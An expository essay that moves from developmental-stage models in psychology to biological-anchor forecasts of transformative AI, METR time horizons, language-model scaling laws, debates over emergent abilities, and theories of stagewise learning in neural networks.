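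An action belongs to the next order up if it meets three conditions, which serve as the model's central axioms:

- It is made up of two or more actions from the order below.
- It organises those actions.
- The organisation is not arbitrary, so that the actions have to fit together in a particular way.

If the actions merely follow one another, they form a chain, and the order doesn't rise. In symbols, where *h* is the order of an action and A and B are two actions of the same order,

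h(A and B in a chain) = h(A) = h(B)

h(an action that coordinates A and B) = h(A) + 1

Arithmetic provides the standard example. Adding 7 and 2 is an action of the same order as multiplying 3 by 7. A worksheet with twenty additions followed by twenty multiplications takes longer but is no higher in order, because a pupil could do the problems in any sequence. To work out 3 × (7 + 2) with the distributive law, the pupil multiplies each number in the brackets by 3 and then adds the results: 3 × 7 + 3 × 2 = 21 + 6 = 27. If she multiplies only the first number, she gets 21 + 2 = 23, which is wrong. The law specifies how multiplication and addition combine, so using it is one order higher than either.

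This answers part of Brainerd's complaint. Researchers can work out a task's order before any child has seen the task, so they can legitimately use the order to predict that higher-order tasks will be harder.

The weak point is the analysis of the task. A pupil can also get 27 by adding 7 and 2 first and multiplying the result by 3, without using the distributive law, so the correct answer alone doesn't show which order of action she performed. Berndt made the same point about the times tables. Fischer gave an example in which the obvious analysis failed. Preschool children could act out a story with three independent dolls before they could manage one with two, although the longer story seems to contain the shorter one. This result shows that two careful analysts can disagree, but not that task analysis is hopeless, since a different analysis of the skills had predicted it.

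The main evidence for the model comes from Rasch analysis, which, as described earlier, places people's abilities and problems' difficulties on one scale. In 2008 Commons, Theo Dawson and several coauthors analysed results on balance-beam problems, in which people work out how weights at different distances will balance. The problems clustered by order on the difficulty scale, and order closely predicted difficulty. The researchers derived the orders from the structure of the problems and the difficulties from people's answers, so the prediction could have failed.

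Still, difficulty may rise with order partly because higher-order problems tend to be longer and less familiar, and because schools teach them later. A convincing test would separate the effect of order from these other factors, for instance by comparing a long, unfamiliar low-order problem with a short, familiar high-order one. Commons, who devised the model, and his close collaborators seem to have run most of the Rasch studies, with little replication by outsiders.

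Even a perfect ranking of problems would describe the problems more than the person solving them. If a girl solves the problems at one order and fails those at the next, we can expect her to fail other problems of that higher order tomorrow, provided her abilities in different subjects develop at the same pace. But the model has no rule for predicting whether or when she will move up. In *Do Stages Belong at the Center of Developmental Theory?*, Dawson (writing as Dawson-Tunik), Fischer and Stein made a related point about stages in general. They wrote that stages are descriptions, valuable because they point to things people can observe, and that a developmental theory needs principles at its centre that can explain and predict.

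## Forecasting AI from the growth of biological minds

Some researchers have used the growth of biological minds to forecast the year engineers will build a machine that matches a human mind. They estimate how much computation it took to produce a human mind, then work out when somebody will be able to afford that much computation.

### A child machine and a retina

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, suggested in 1950 that engineers imitate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks later research on development has made this idea more interesting. Species with long childhoods tend to be more intelligent and flexible as adults, and she argues that childhood gives an animal a protected time to explore before it has to plan and compete. Her argument may help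 someone design a learning machine, but it doesn't imply a date by which one will be built.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive by about 2010. Starting from the retina, whose workings scientists understood unusually well, he estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He then extended a graph of computer speeds to find when supercomputers would reach that rate. They reached it in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), but human-level AI did not arrive then. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain's rate at 2 × 10¹⁶, two thousand times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023.

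### Cotra's six anchors

The most careful forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation asked her in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She narrowed the question to *transformative* AI, meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it.

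Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, divides Cotra's method into two questions: how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with 2020 methods, and when a developer will be able to afford it. The first is much harder, because nobody has trained such a model. Cotra used the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, but it isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain. She considered six answers, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

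| Anchor | What Cotra assumed | Operations needed (median or centre) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | as much as one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-like network with feedback every 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-like network with feedback every 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
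| Long horizon | a brain-like network with feedback every 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | as much as all nervous systems computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The lifetime anchor is simple enough to work by hand. Thirty-two years is 32 × 365.25 × 24 × 60 × 60, or about 10⁹ seconds. Cotra's central figure for the brain's speed, from a review by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, was about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Multiplying the two gives

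10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Moravec's rate would give 10²² operations, and Kurzweil's 2 × 10²⁵. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022 without causing anything like an industrial revolution. So the simple product was wrong as a forecast within two years.

Cotra raised the median to about 10²⁸ operations, 10,000 times the product above, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The lower figure would also have implied that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, might have used enough computation to be transformative. (Epoch AI gives the unadjusted figure as 10²⁷, which would require a brain running at 10¹⁸ operations a second.) The adjustment is larger than the gap between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing speed.

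For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The other four anchors don't add up any biological process. They assume a model that runs about as fast as a brain, then use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, to estimate how much data it would need. Roughly,

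total = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra called the "seconds per example" the *effective horizon length*, meaning how long the model has to work before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. This might be the time it takes to read a sentence if the task is to answer a true-or-false question about it, but it could be months if the task is to run a company.

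To answer the second question, Cotra extended three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. Together with the anchors, these trends gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she posted the work for comment, Cotra warned that many of its inputs "aren't pinned down well".

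### Changing one input at a time

A simplified version of the model shows which inputs matter. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, 100 billion times as many, or 36.5 doublings. If algorithmic efficiency and computation per dollar each double every 2.5 years and spending doubles every two, effective computation doubles 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 times a year. At that rate, 36.5 doublings take 28 years and end in 2048, close to Cotra's own median. This calculation leaves out the burst of spending she expected before 2025 and the limits she set on later growth.

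| Change to the simplified model | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 2048 |
| Horizon ten times shorter | 2046 |
| Horizon ten times longer | 2051 |
| Brain ten times faster | 2053 |
| Lifetime anchor instead of medium horizon | 2032 |
| Evolution anchor instead of medium horizon | 2065 or later |
| Algorithms twice as efficient every 16 months | 2042 |
| Algorithms three times as efficient every year | 2035 |

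A tenfold error in the horizon moves the date by less than three years, because exponential growth soon makes up the difference. A tenfold error in the brain's speed matters more. Cotra's formulas give a faster brain a larger network, which needs more data, so ten times the speed means about 63 times the computation. Errors in the growth rates matter most, because they compound every year.

Engineers can measure past chip prices, spending and efficiency gains on a fixed task, but nobody has independently measured the horizon a transformative model would need, the right weights for the anchors, or the adjustment from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty. It could be anything from one second to a billion seconds, which gives a 23-year range in the simplified model. The economist David Roodman reviewed the draft, and his main objection in *Roodman's Thoughts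 on Biological Anchors* was to its "ecumenical" approach. One forecaster later recalled putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030.

### Does a brain's computation tell us anything about a machine's?

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was a mistake. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use power very differently. He thought they would use computation just as differently, and that computation seems a better yardstick than power only because we know less about how they use it.

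Yudkowsky argued that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec graphed only the available computing power. More knowledge should reduce the amount needed, both by making today's method more efficient and because researchers may switch to a method that nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky also objected to Cotra's estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years. He found it absurd that, at this rate, someone with the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players a decade later, with 8 to 16 times as much computation.

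He also complained that forecasters always seem to put human-level AI thirty years away, a pattern named after the writer Charles Platt, and that Cotra had done the same.

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that one process can set a limit on another even if the two are very different. Human engineers can probably produce a mind with no more computation than blind evolution needed, so he treated the anchors as rough upper bounds. He argued that anyone who expected AI to take a thousand years should change their mind if they learned that a student could soon rerun all of evolution for $1,000. He would also have taken a forecast based on power consumption seriously if performance had risen steadily with power, as it had with computation. In response to Platt's law, he said that his own median was forty years away and that he knew people who had used the same report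 to reach fifteen years or less.

One reader argued that evolution and human research follow such different paths that anyone using one to forecast the other must first show a connection. Another replied that there is a connection, because AI researchers have copied ideas from the brain.

Karnofsky seems right about upper bounds, but an upper bound doesn't give a median. Cotra thought her probabilities were most reasonably read as a rough central estimate, neither cautious nor aggressive. Even if engineers will need no more than evolution did, a central estimate also requires knowing roughly how much less they will need, and we can't get that number from biology.

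### How the forecast did

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to about 2040. She made this change without new evidence about brains, mainly because she had lowered the level of capability she required. She now thought that a model able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could quickly help build the rest, and that such a model might need only short-horizon training.

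Researchers at DeepMind found that large models train most efficiently on more data than Cotra's scaling law called for. This discovery made AI cheaper to improve, yet correcting for it pushed her forecast later. The anchor fixed the size of the model by comparison with a brain, so using more data raised the estimated cost of training. Some readers thought this showed that the forecast relied too heavily on the brain comparison.

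Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, credits Cotra with expecting progress to come from larger training runs, and with roughly predicting the growth in spending and the fall in prices. Her biggest error was on algorithmic progress, which she assumed would be about 30% a year and Epoch AI later estimated at about 200%. Total effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of her model, had expected 3.6-fold. When another analyst put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, its median forecast moved from 2043 to about 2030.

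Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source found that the computation needed to match an old image classifier had halved every 16 months. She slowed this to two to three years because she thought progress would be harder on a transformative task than on a narrow, well-defined one. In the simplified model, that judgement alone accounts for six years of the gap between her forecast and today's forecasts of earlier dates. But even the 16-month figure was too slow, apparently because researchers had more room to improve the most advanced models than an old classifier.

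Yudkowsky's forecasts had mixed results. He was right to distrust the estimated rate of algorithmic progress and to expect AGI before 2050. But he also expected that scaling up a GPT-style model would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3, and he doubted that researchers would reach AGI by a known route unless they did so very soon. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new paradigm of the kind he had in mind had appeared by February 2026, only a smaller change around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering.

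The corrected date of 2030 supports the method less than Astral Codex Ten suggests. The blog takes it as a good sign because it matches what many people now expect, but the analyst chose the new inputs after seeing how the years to 2025 had gone. Transformative AI also hasn't arrived, so neither 2030 nor 2052 has been tested out of sample. The inputs that have been tested against events are all trends in technology. The biological part has hardly been tested, and according to the retrospective, removing every anchor except a brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

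### A trend without a theory

Forecasters can also extrapolate from trends in AI performance, without using biology. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, records how long human experts take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software forecasts she had made in January for the whole year already looked much too conservative.

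METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. It showed that the doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts. The last column extends each line from Opus 4.5 to a month of work, taken as 167 hours.

| Data used | Doubling time | Month-long tasks by |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
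| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

These forecasts need only a past measurement and a trend line, and later measurements can prove them wrong. Four months after Opus 4.5, the slowest trend implies a time horizon of about 8 hours and the fastest about 14. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and measured a horizon of at least 16 hours. This is only one model, and METR corrected its method the same month, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, but the result fits the fastest trend much better than the slowest.

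Further checks have become harder, just as the best-known trend in AI forecasting has reached the range forecasters most wanted to see. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short, and it called its June figures not robust. No theory explains why the doubling time shortened, so nobody can deduce whether it will shorten again, hold or lengthen.

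### Why the dates still differ by decades

Forecasters are often predicting different events. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had moved the group's dates slightly earlier still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked about a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050, assuming such a system arrives before 2100. The two forecasts are consistent, though few people seem to believe both.

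Even for the same event, forecasting a date from a trend requires knowing what level the trend must reach. The AI Futures team has guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself, but nobody has measured this. Cotra faced much the same unknown in having to guess how long a transformative model's tasks would be.

Forecast dates also depend on the shape of the curve. If each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before, the curve bends upwards and the dates come sooner. A critique of the AI Futures model on Longterm Wiki found that changing the one number that controls this bend could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The critique suggests that the time horizon may be too poorly defined to settle this number, and it favours more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up researchers' work.

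Forecasters can disagree even when they share a model. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project thought his biggest remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo about when the coder would arrive was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading. Forecasts also differ because they start from different assumptions. In an older comparison by Epoch AI, Cotra's model had a median of 2052, while a method that assumed little beyond how long researchers had been trying had a median after 2100.

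At least one dispute should end soon. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that a probability of about 6%. It also spelled out what would have to happen for the prediction to count as true.

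## Training curves: forecasting error and forecasting abilities

An engineer training a neural network can record nearly everything about it, whereas a psychologist studying a child can ask only a few dozen questions a week and has to guess at the rest. The network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. It reads text and guesses the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of guesses, the training software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the guesses better. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing in this process is hidden. Researchers choose the rule by which the network changes, can save every parameter at every step, and can repeat the experiment as often as their budget allows. Training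 is still hard to understand because the network, the data and the learning rule interact in very complicated ways.

Engineers can also follow a single network throughout its training, whereas Piaget's followers often had to infer one child's growth from the averages of many children. If any developing system's abilities can be forecast from its growth, a network's should be. In practice, engineers can forecast a network's error very well but its abilities much less well.

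### A formula for error

The number, called the *loss*, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.61. The model's loss is the average over a large amount of text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, roughly, and read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The researchers then fitted a scaling law to the final losses:

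L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

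Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

size penalty: 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083

text penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,520 = 0.163

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14% (e^−1.94).

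DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the same formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same amount of computation, or *compute*, to train, which is roughly 6 × N × D operations. So the formula implied that DeepMind could have trained a better model with the same compute by making it a quarter of the size and using more text. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which was over four times larger than any model used to fit the formula. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 collections on which the researchers compared them.

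The constants themselves were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's graphs, then fitted the formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

They found two mistakes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in its paper, which raises the text penalty by about 13% for a typical amount of text. The software that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, as the original researchers confirmed.

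Correcting the constants changes Chinchilla's predicted loss only slightly, from 1.94 to 1.97, but it changes the formula's other implications a lot. At Chinchilla's scale, the optimal ratio falls from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind had actually used, based on its other two methods. The amount by which unlimited model size and training text could still lower Chinchilla's loss falls from 0.25 to 0.16. So a formula can forecast loss well near the data even when its parts, which are supposed to measure things like the unpredictability of language, are inaccurate.

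The advice to use 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that one ratio works for models of very different sizes because the two exponents are nearly equal, so the best ratio barely changes with the compute budget. This ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text per parameter because small models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

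The formula describes existing training runs better than it predicts runs that use much more compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula described DeepMind's data well when it was fitted to the whole dataset. When it was fitted to runs that used less compute and used to predict runs that used more, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

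### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI could afford to train GPT-4 only once, so it wanted to know in advance how the run would turn out. It trained much smaller models by the same methods and fitted a curve to their losses:

L = a × C^b + c

where C is compute and b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as compute grows. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the big run began, without looking at any partial results, and tested it on the company's own program code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss landed almost exactly on the curve.

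OpenAI also forecast an ability, which was more ambitious. HumanEval is a set of small programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^−k

and registered its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, rather as a tester using the Rasch model would estimate difficulty from other players' results. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one OpenAI plotted, and almost as good for most of the others. The main miss was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did *worse* than predicted.

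This forecast is much better than anything in Piaget because its inputs were available beforehand, its output was a number, and it could have been proved wrong. But OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor its compute, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise. OpenAI also limited the method to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. It therefore forecast how much GPT-4 would improve at things small models could already occasionally do, rather than whether it would gain a new ability.

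The Hindsight Neglect task asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and the result. Suppose a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and he wins. It was still a bad bet, but a model may be misled by the result. In earlier tests, larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so anyone extrapolating from that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did well. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

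### How the same error can hide different abilities

A model can have a low loss and still lack some of the abilities its training text calls for, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model's probability of getting such tokens right rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the overall loss falls by only 0.0002, so the training curve looks the same even though the model has learned arithmetic.

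Loss is still a useful guide to a model's abilities. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models of different sizes that reached the same loss also tended to get similar scores on other tests. But to forecast an ability from loss, a forecaster needs to know which score goes with each loss for that particular ability. This relationship has to be worked out from models that have already been tested, and it may not hold at losses that no model has reached.

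### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. On a graph of scores against compute, the line stays near random guessing and then rises sharply. GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit sums needed 175 billion. The paper lists dozens of such cases and concludes that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the scores of small models.

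Scores on a test can stay flat as models grow and still rise at a larger scale. In a test called Word in Context, the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the design was at fault and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM later scored above chance with much the same design and about eight times as much compute, so the design was not at fault.

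The model size at which an ability appears also differs between model families. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the smallest models to do clearly better than guessing had 175 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family, 280 billion in the Gopher family and 70 billion in the Chinchilla family. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower such thresholds.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. If a problem has twenty steps and a model gets credit only when every step is right, then, if the steps are independent,

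chance of full marks = (chance of getting each step right)^20

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right | Chance of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Between the second row and the fourth, the share of steps the model gets right rises by less than a fifth, but the model becomes 31 times as likely to get every step of a question right. On a test with 100 questions, a model that gets 80% of steps right would probably answer one question correctly or none, and an observer might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

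Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a smooth slope. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They then looked at the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One required the answer to match exactly, and the other required the model to give the correct option the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-processing networks seem to develop a sudden ability by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

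Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were giving higher probabilities to the right answers even while their test scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, and some evidence supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and a Chinese exam stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain point and then rose, even when measured with the continuous metrics that were supposed to remove such bends. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a look-up puzzle that a network can't solve at all without a minimum number of layers, however its answers are scored.

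I̶t seems right that many of the reported jumps came from harsh scoring.

That explains why an ability can look sudden, but it doesn't predict when the ability will appear. To predict that, a forecaster would need the per-step success rate of a model that nobody has trained yet, and the 2023 paper rescored the answers of existing models. All-or-nothing scoring also often measures what people care about. For example, a bank payment won't reach the right account if one of the account number's 20 digits is wrong.

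The argument has improved how researchers test claims of emergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that, before claiming an ability is emergent, researchers try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompt wording, and look inside the network for signs of progress that preceded the jump.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Smooth scoring was not enough to forecast abilities. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice tests and followed each question through every stage of the scoring.

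The first measure was the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. On a set of school science questions, this measure had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Counting only the listed answers, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one, reduced that share to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further.

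The score is hard to forecast because it depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong answers get 0.2 each, the model picks the right one. If one of the wrong answers gets 0.5, the model picks that instead. To forecast the score, we therefore need to know how the probability of each wrong answer will change as the model grows. These changes don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift between wrong answers matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one. The Brier score, one of the smooth scores that had made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, didn't restore the lost correlation, since it also depends on the wrong answers.

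### How often the forecasts work

Downstream scaling laws are formulas that predict test scores from the loss or from compute. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved in the simple, regular way that such formulas assume. On some of the other 28, larger models did worse. On others, scores rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extend from its lower end.

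A law that works in one laboratory may also fail in another. Two research groups tested models on the same set of common-sense questions, though the models and the number of answer choices differed somewhat. One group's scores rose smoothly with scale, while the other's rose and fell. The text used to measure the loss can matter too. On one reading test, one training collection looked better than another, or not, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on program code.

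The 39% comes from one set of tasks and models and may not hold for others. Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may raise it. Averages over dozens of tasks are easier to forecast than single tasks, which is more useful to an investor than to somebody who wants to know about one dangerous skill.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It fits test scores directly to the training budget, without using the loss, and reports that scores on several popular benchmarks can be predicted this way. This is compatible with Lourie and colleagues' findings, since these benchmarks could all belong to the minority of tasks that scale predictably. A forecaster would still want a way to tell in advance whether a new task belongs to that minority.

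*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a formula to predict how other networks' scores will continue, based on their scores so far and their loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. The network predicts well with almost no theory of intelligence built in. But it needs a model's early results on a task to predict later ones, so it can't help with a task that nobody has tried.

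The Hoffmann formula also has no term for the training that developers do after a model has learned from text, such as rewarding good answers. This omission has become a bigger problem since GPT-4. In 2023 OpenAI found that such training made little difference to GPT-4's exam results. But according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), recent studies find that it often brings out latent abilities, so models with similar compute can differ widely.

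### Learning in small pieces

Even where the curves forecast loss well, they don't explain why it falls so smoothly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation, the *quantization model*, in 2023. They supposed that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, such as how to continue a numbered list. In their model, the network either has a given piece or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently useful pieces first.

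Suppose the kth most useful piece comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), so that a few pieces are needed all the time and most are needed rarely. If every missing piece costs the same whenever it comes up, the loss that remains after the network has learned n pieces is the sum of the frequencies of all the others:

remaining loss ∝ 1/n^α

If the number of pieces a network can hold grows in proportion to its parameters, this gives the size term of the Hoffmann formula. A smooth curve can therefore be made of thousands of sudden steps, just as a class average can rise smoothly even when each child improves suddenly.

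The researchers tested this on an artificial problem made of many small puzzles, whose frequencies they chose. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, generally starting with the more common ones, and the total loss fell smoothly. In this setting, the theory roughly predicts what the network will learn next. The evidence from real language models was weaker. The loss dropped suddenly on some tokens and gradually on others, and the researchers found candidate pieces by analysing a trained model. Nobody has a list of the pieces in human language and their frequencies, so the theory can't be used to predict when a model will learn, say, to infer a card-sorting rule.

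The theory makes one prediction that we can check against the corrected formula. If the network needs to see a piece a fixed number of times to learn it, the exponent for text should be α/(1 + α). The original α of 0.34 gives 0.25, close to the published 0.28. The corrected α of 0.348 gives 0.26, but the corrected exponent for text is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. That counts against the simplest version of the theory, though a version in which pieces differ in difficulty or in the resources needed to learn them might still hold. Besiroglu and colleagues noted that theorists, including Michaud, had used the original constants.

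### Stages in a network's training

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, explains sudden changes differently. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters can work equally well. Suppose a network has only two parameters, x and y. If the loss rises as x² + y², the settings whose loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum form a disc, and halving the tolerance halves its area. If y makes no difference and the loss rises only as x², they form a strip, and halving the tolerance shrinks its area by only 29%. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures how quickly this region shrinks as the tolerance falls. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A low λ means that the parameters don't have to be very precise, so the solution counts as simple in this theory.

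An ideal learner who has seen n examples prefers, roughly, the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 2.00 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 1.99 and a λ of 20. After 1,000 examples, the total is 2,069 for the simple solution and 2,128 for the complicated one, so the learner selects the simple one. After 10,000 examples, the totals are 20,092 and 20,084, so it selects the complicated one. The learner switches suddenly, at about 9,100 examples, even though the examples arrive one at a time.

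Real networks aren't ideal learners of this kind, so researchers have to check whether the theory fits them. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained one on text and the other to fit lines to numbers. They used changes in λ to divide training into stages, then looked at what the networks could do in each. The language model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and later formed the internal parts that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the same passage.

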